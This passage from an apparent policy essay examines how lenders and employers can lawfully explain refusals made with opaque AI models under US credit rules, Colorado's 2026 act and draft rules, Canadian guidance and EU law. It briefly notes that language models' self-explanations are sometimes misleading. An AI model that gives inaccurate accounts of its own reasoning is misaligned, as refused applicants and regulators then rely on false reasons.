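Another change has made individual reasons more important. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the federal credit rules stopped recognising disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects, on 21 July 2026. Karlan and Kugelberg's best argument against a right to explanation was that audits detect discrimination better than refusal letters do. An audit can still reveal that a model refuses one group far more often, but that disparity alone no longer violates the rules. Someone would have to show that the lender treated applicants differently because of who they were, and the reasons for individual refusals are valuable evidence for that.

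### Colorado and Canada

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before most of it could take effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the new act, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. From 1 January 2027, the act covers technology that materially influences decisions about credit, jobs, housing, insurance, education, healthcare and public benefits. Organisations must tell people when they use such technology. After an unfavourable decision, they have 30 days to describe the technology's role in plain language. People can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Davis Polk notes that the legislature dropped the earlier law's mandatory impact assessments, risk-management programmes and duty of reasonable care. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in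 May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new act.

Of these laws, the state's draft rules come closest to what the argument for transparency calls for. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an organisation would break the law if it couldn't explain how the technology influenced a decision or accurately give the principal reasons for an unfavourable result. It would also have to reveal inferences. If an employer's model inferred from a year out of work that a candidate was unreliable, the employer would have to identify both the inference and the fact behind it. The draft dates from August 2026, and its final wording may differ, since the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* scheduled a revised version for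 September and a hearing for 26 October.

The strictest part of the draft would do little for a refused borrower. A lender that sends the notice required by federal credit law also satisfies the Colorado rule, provided it acts within 30 days and tells the applicant how to get details of the technology, correct their data and request a review. The borrower therefore gets reasons that meet the federal standard, while a rejected job candidate often gets reasons that meet Colorado's stricter one. Neither can sue under the act itself, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give an organisation 60 days to fix any violation that seems fixable.

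Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers AI models and makes explainability part of how banks and insurers assess and manage the risk of their models. This may lead a bank to reject a model that none of its staff can explain, but it does not give customers a right to know why they were refused.

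### Whether opacity is a legal blocker

In the United States and the EU, the law forbids lenders from refusing people without accurate reasons. A lender therefore can't lawfully rely on a model to refuse people if it can't find out why the model recommends refusals, but it can sometimes establish the reasons without seeing inside the model. Dario Amodei's 2025 essay is partly right that, for some uses, people's inability to see inside AI models is "literally a legal blocker". His example was mortgage assessment, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions.

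The easiest lawful design is a hybrid in which a language model reads the letters and fills in a form, and a scorecard makes the decision. The factors on the form are the ones "actually scored", so the lender can take its reasons straight from the scorecard, even though the language model remains opaque.

A lender that lets the language model judge the whole file will find it harder to explain a refusal. It can't simply copy the model's self-explanation into the refusal letter, because such explanations are sometimes misleading and the American rule doesn't allow for errors. The lender could instead rerun each refused application with different facts and report the ones that changed the result. The CJEU's remark about different data suggests that a European court might accept such an explanation. In the United States, the question seems to be open. Stratyfy, a company that sells interpretable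 credit models, says in Consumer Reports' *Transparency, Explainability, and Interpretability in AI/ML Credit Underwriting Models* that regulators have not taken a firm position on whether post hoc explanations are good enough. Stratyfy benefits commercially when lenders doubt this, but the commentary also leaves the question open.

Buijsman's arrangement, in which the model only approves and people make all the refusals, may not avoid the problem. Under the CFPB's commentary, if a scoring system neither approves nor denies an application and a person then refuses it, the lender must give reasons from both stages. If a regulator treated the language model as the scoring system, the lender would still have to tell the applicant why the model had not approved the loan. The lender could avoid this by having officers judge every application without the model, but then it would gain nothing from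 having one.

Opacity makes compliance more expensive and less certain, especially when a model makes the whole decision. Compliance is still possible, and lenders such as Affirm already use models with the same design as language models. A better tool for reading a model's internals would help mainly by making it cheaper for lenders to find the true reasons for a decision.

### How little a lawful explanation can contain

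A lender can meet these standards and still tell the applicant very little. The CFPB's commentary allows it to name a factor without explaining how or why the factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the period was too short. In the mortgage case, a letter that gave only "debt-to-income ratio" as the reason could be lawful. The applicant wouldn't learn the limit or the lender's figure, so couldn't discover that the figure included the paid-off car loan.

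Colorado's draft rules would require specific reasons, but "credit score and length of employment" would count as specific enough. A credit score summarizes many facts, so an applicant who learns that it was too low still doesn't know why. US law partly deals with this by requiring lenders to disclose the score and up to four or five key factors that lowered it. Under the commentary, these factors don't replace the lender's own reasons for the refusal.

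These rules leave out most of what, on Vredenburgh's account, makes an explanation useful for contesting a decision. She wants the lender to state its rule and the reason for it. American law requires only the factors behind a decision, though they must be the real ones. The European standard is more demanding, because "procedure and principles" includes how the lender used the data. But if a court accepts a single counterfactual as sufficient, an applicant could still receive advice that is true but useless, like the family that reduced its assets and remained ineligible because of its home.

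Legislators have some reason to require so little. An inspector can check thousands of letters for a list of factors, but judging whether each letter would help its reader takes much longer. Short standard reasons are also easier to compare between lenders. However, neither advantage gives a lender that already knows the limit and both figures a good reason to leave them out.

### Reasons that nobody has

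In the SCHUFA case, the credit bureau had an explanation but kept it secret. A lender that uses another company's language model may find that even the supplier doesn't know why the model recommended a refusal. The CJEU placed the duty on whoever produces the score, but that wouldn't produce an explanation in this situation, because neither company has one.

Colorado's draft rules try to pass available information along the supply chain. Under them, developers should, where appropriate, give their customers instructions for determining the main factors behind an individual output. A company that builds a lending product on someone else's language model must obtain that developer's documentation as far as possible and pass it on. But if the documentation doesn't help, the lender is the one that breaks the law. Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, concludes that employers in Colorado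 will not be able to use a tool for employment decisions if its vendor can't supply the principal reasons behind an individual result.

Making the lender responsible is reasonable even though it has the least access to the model, because it chose to use the model when it could have used a scorecard, and the applicant had no say in either. It also gives the lender a reason to demand better terms from suppliers. The most useful terms would be permission to submit altered applications and a promise to keep each version of the model available. Without that promise, if the supplier replaces the model after a refusal but before the applicant asks for an explanation, the lender can experiment only on a model that didn't make the recommendation. Colorado's rules would let the applicant find out the version number, but that doesn't help if nobody can run that version any more.

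### What legal duties show about moral ones

For about half a century, American lenders have given reasons for their credit decisions and have continued to lend, which supports Vredenburgh's view that the burden of giving reasons is tolerable. But for most of that time, the reasons came from loan officers and scorecards, so this history can't show that the same is true for a lender whose language model makes the decision.

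The American rule also avoids the complaint that defenders of explanation hold machines to a special standard, because human decision-makers must give accurate reasons too. When a person decides, the reasons must relate to the factors that person actually reviewed, which is close to what the symmetry thesis recommends. The GDPR is more open to the complaint because its right depends on automation. The CJEU justifies the distinction by the particular risks that automated processing poses to people's rights. A good example is the risk that one model will repeat the same mistake across many decisions.

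Laws are weak evidence of where moral duties end. When the CFPB withdrew its circular on complex models, refused applicants needed reasons as much as before. The Consumer Credit Directive usually covers personal loans but excludes mortgages, yet someone who loses a home because they were refused credit has the same claim to know why in either case. Lawmakers draw such lines because of existing legislation, lobbying and the limits of what regulators can enforce. A lender that complies with the law may therefore still owe the applicant a better explanation.
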